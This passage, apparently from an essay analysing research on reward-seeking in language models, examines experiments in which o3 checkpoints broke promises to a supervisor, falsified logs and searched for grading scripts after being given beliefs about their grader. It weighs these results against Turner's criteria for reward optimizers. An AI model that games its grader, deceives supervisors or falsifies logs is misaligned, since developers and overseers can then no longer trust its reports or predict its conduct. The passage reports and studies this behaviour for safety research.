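Here, a is the model's general inclination to break the promise, and w is how much more the grader's preference counts than the leadership's. Based on the percentages in the table, w is about 0.37 for the early checkpoint and 2.1 for the late one.

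Policy-gradient updates can raise w whenever a correct belief about the grader improves the score on a training task. Because tasks share weights, a higher w can also affect choices that never came up in training. If the model later acquires a new belief about the grader, b changes, and so does its behavior. Højmark and colleagues changed b with documents alone, without rewarding either choice. A policy could likewise choose an action that training never reinforced, or even one that training made less likely, because it now believes the action will score well.

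o3's updates still reinforced only reasoning and actions that the model had sampled. But to predict what the model would do, a developer with a complete list of the rewarded actions would also need to know what the model believed about its grader.

The study is weaker evidence about the reach claim. The late checkpoint already broke promises, and o3 had presumably used all the coding styles before, so the beliefs only affected which familiar actions the models chose. A model that could also plan might use such a belief to choose a plan it had never tried, but the experiments didn't test this.

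### How much the evidence can bear

All the o3 results come from one training run, and the honesty results come from only two of its checkpoints. None of these checkpoints is the o3 that OpenAI released. In OpenAI's test about falsifying logs, the late checkpoint took the dishonest option 95.2 percent of the time and the released model 0.7 percent. Written reasoning about grading and oversight also fell, from 54.9 to 2.7 percent. OpenAI can't yet tell whether safety training gave the model better reasons or taught it not to write the old ones down. On an impossible programming task, written reasoning about grading and oversight fell only from 62.1 to 58.3 percent.

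Evidence from other models is less direct. Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues (2026) cite two Anthropic system cards, the safety reports published with its models, in *Measuring Reward-Seeking by Instilling Contrastive Beliefs*, a shorter account of their work. According to these reports, a monitor of Claude Opus 4.8's internal activity detected awareness of a grader in about 5 percent of sampled training episodes. Claude Fable 5 increasingly tracked whether it could exploit its training tasks, and this tracking can affect its behavior.

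Instilling beliefs through fine-tuning is also an imperfect method, because it produces a new model and the researchers assume that only the intended beliefs have changed. Some beliefs also take hold less well than others. The model trained to please the leadership always gave the European law's preference correctly after reading only about the law, but did so only 27 percent of the time when it had also read about the leadership's opposite preference.

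The o3 checkpoints could recall the preferences when asked directly, but while coding they almost never mentioned any party except the grader. A coding task may bring graders to mind more readily than executives who prefer a certain style of quotation mark, and this association could have strengthened as o3 did more coding. Højmark and colleagues suggest testing a conflict between the grader's preference and Python's official style guide, which is at least as closely tied to coding as the grader is, but they haven't yet run that experiment.

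They also searched about 80,000 responses for signs that the models recognized the documents as a trick, and found one that raised the possibility that the grader's preference was a red herring. The search could detect only written doubts, and more capable models may be harder to fool.

Even a perfect version of the experiment couldn't show whether a model values high scores for themselves or wants them so that developers don't retrain it and change some other goal it has, because it would follow the grader in either case. Redwood Research's *Fitness-Seekers* argues that several motives close to reward-seeking are at least as plausible. For example, a model might just want to succeed at its task and treat the grader as the authority on what counts as success.

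### Turner's criteria

Despite these limits, the results are hard to reconcile with a goal claim that rules out any pursuit of reward. Turner's argument about the reward button assumed that successful runs involve no predictions of reward, and o3's written reasoning shows that this assumption fails for at least some language models. But Turner's own prediction is only about reward optimizers. To refute it, a credible published result must show a system trained by reinforcement learning that meets three conditions:

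1. When it has to choose between more reward without completing the task and completing the task without more reward, it chooses the reward more than 70 percent of the time, across varied tasks.
2. This behavior came from standard training, without instructions to maximize reward or examples of doing so.
3. The system tries to influence the reward signal itself, for example by tampering with it or deceiving the process that assigns it, and doesn't merely find an unintended solution.

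The 87 percent figure does not satisfy the first condition, because the grader in that case rewarded finishing the task, so the model gave up honesty rather than task completion. The 9 percent figure is more relevant because those models believed that the grader rewarded honesty, so they had to choose between earning reward and finishing the task. They kept their promise in 91 percent of runs, and *Reward is not the optimization target* treats choosing reward over the task as the mark of a reward optimizer. But a model may keep a promise for other reasons, and the early checkpoint kept its promise in 76 percent of runs. Two honesty tests are also too few to count as varied tasks, so the study meets the first condition at most in part.

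The o3 checkpoints largely meet the second condition. Their reward-seeking grew during ordinary training, and the documents added later contained claims about reward but no examples of a model pursuing it. Both checkpoints had the same pretraining, so pretraining alone can't explain the difference between them. Reinforcement learning may still have strengthened an idea about how AIs behave that the model had learned from its training data. Refuting Turner's second prediction would require stricter evidence, such as a replication with a model that was never trained on text about AI.

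The study doesn't meet the third condition. The model deceived a supervisor inside the scenario, but it didn't try to change its score or mislead the grader. In some other tests where the checkpoints could run commands, they looked for grading scripts or similar files in about a quarter to a third of runs, but reading a grader is different from altering it. The promise test also gave the model no reward signal to alter. A follow-up experiment could instill the same two beliefs in a late checkpoint and give it an editable reward file, like the one in Denison and colleagues' experiment.
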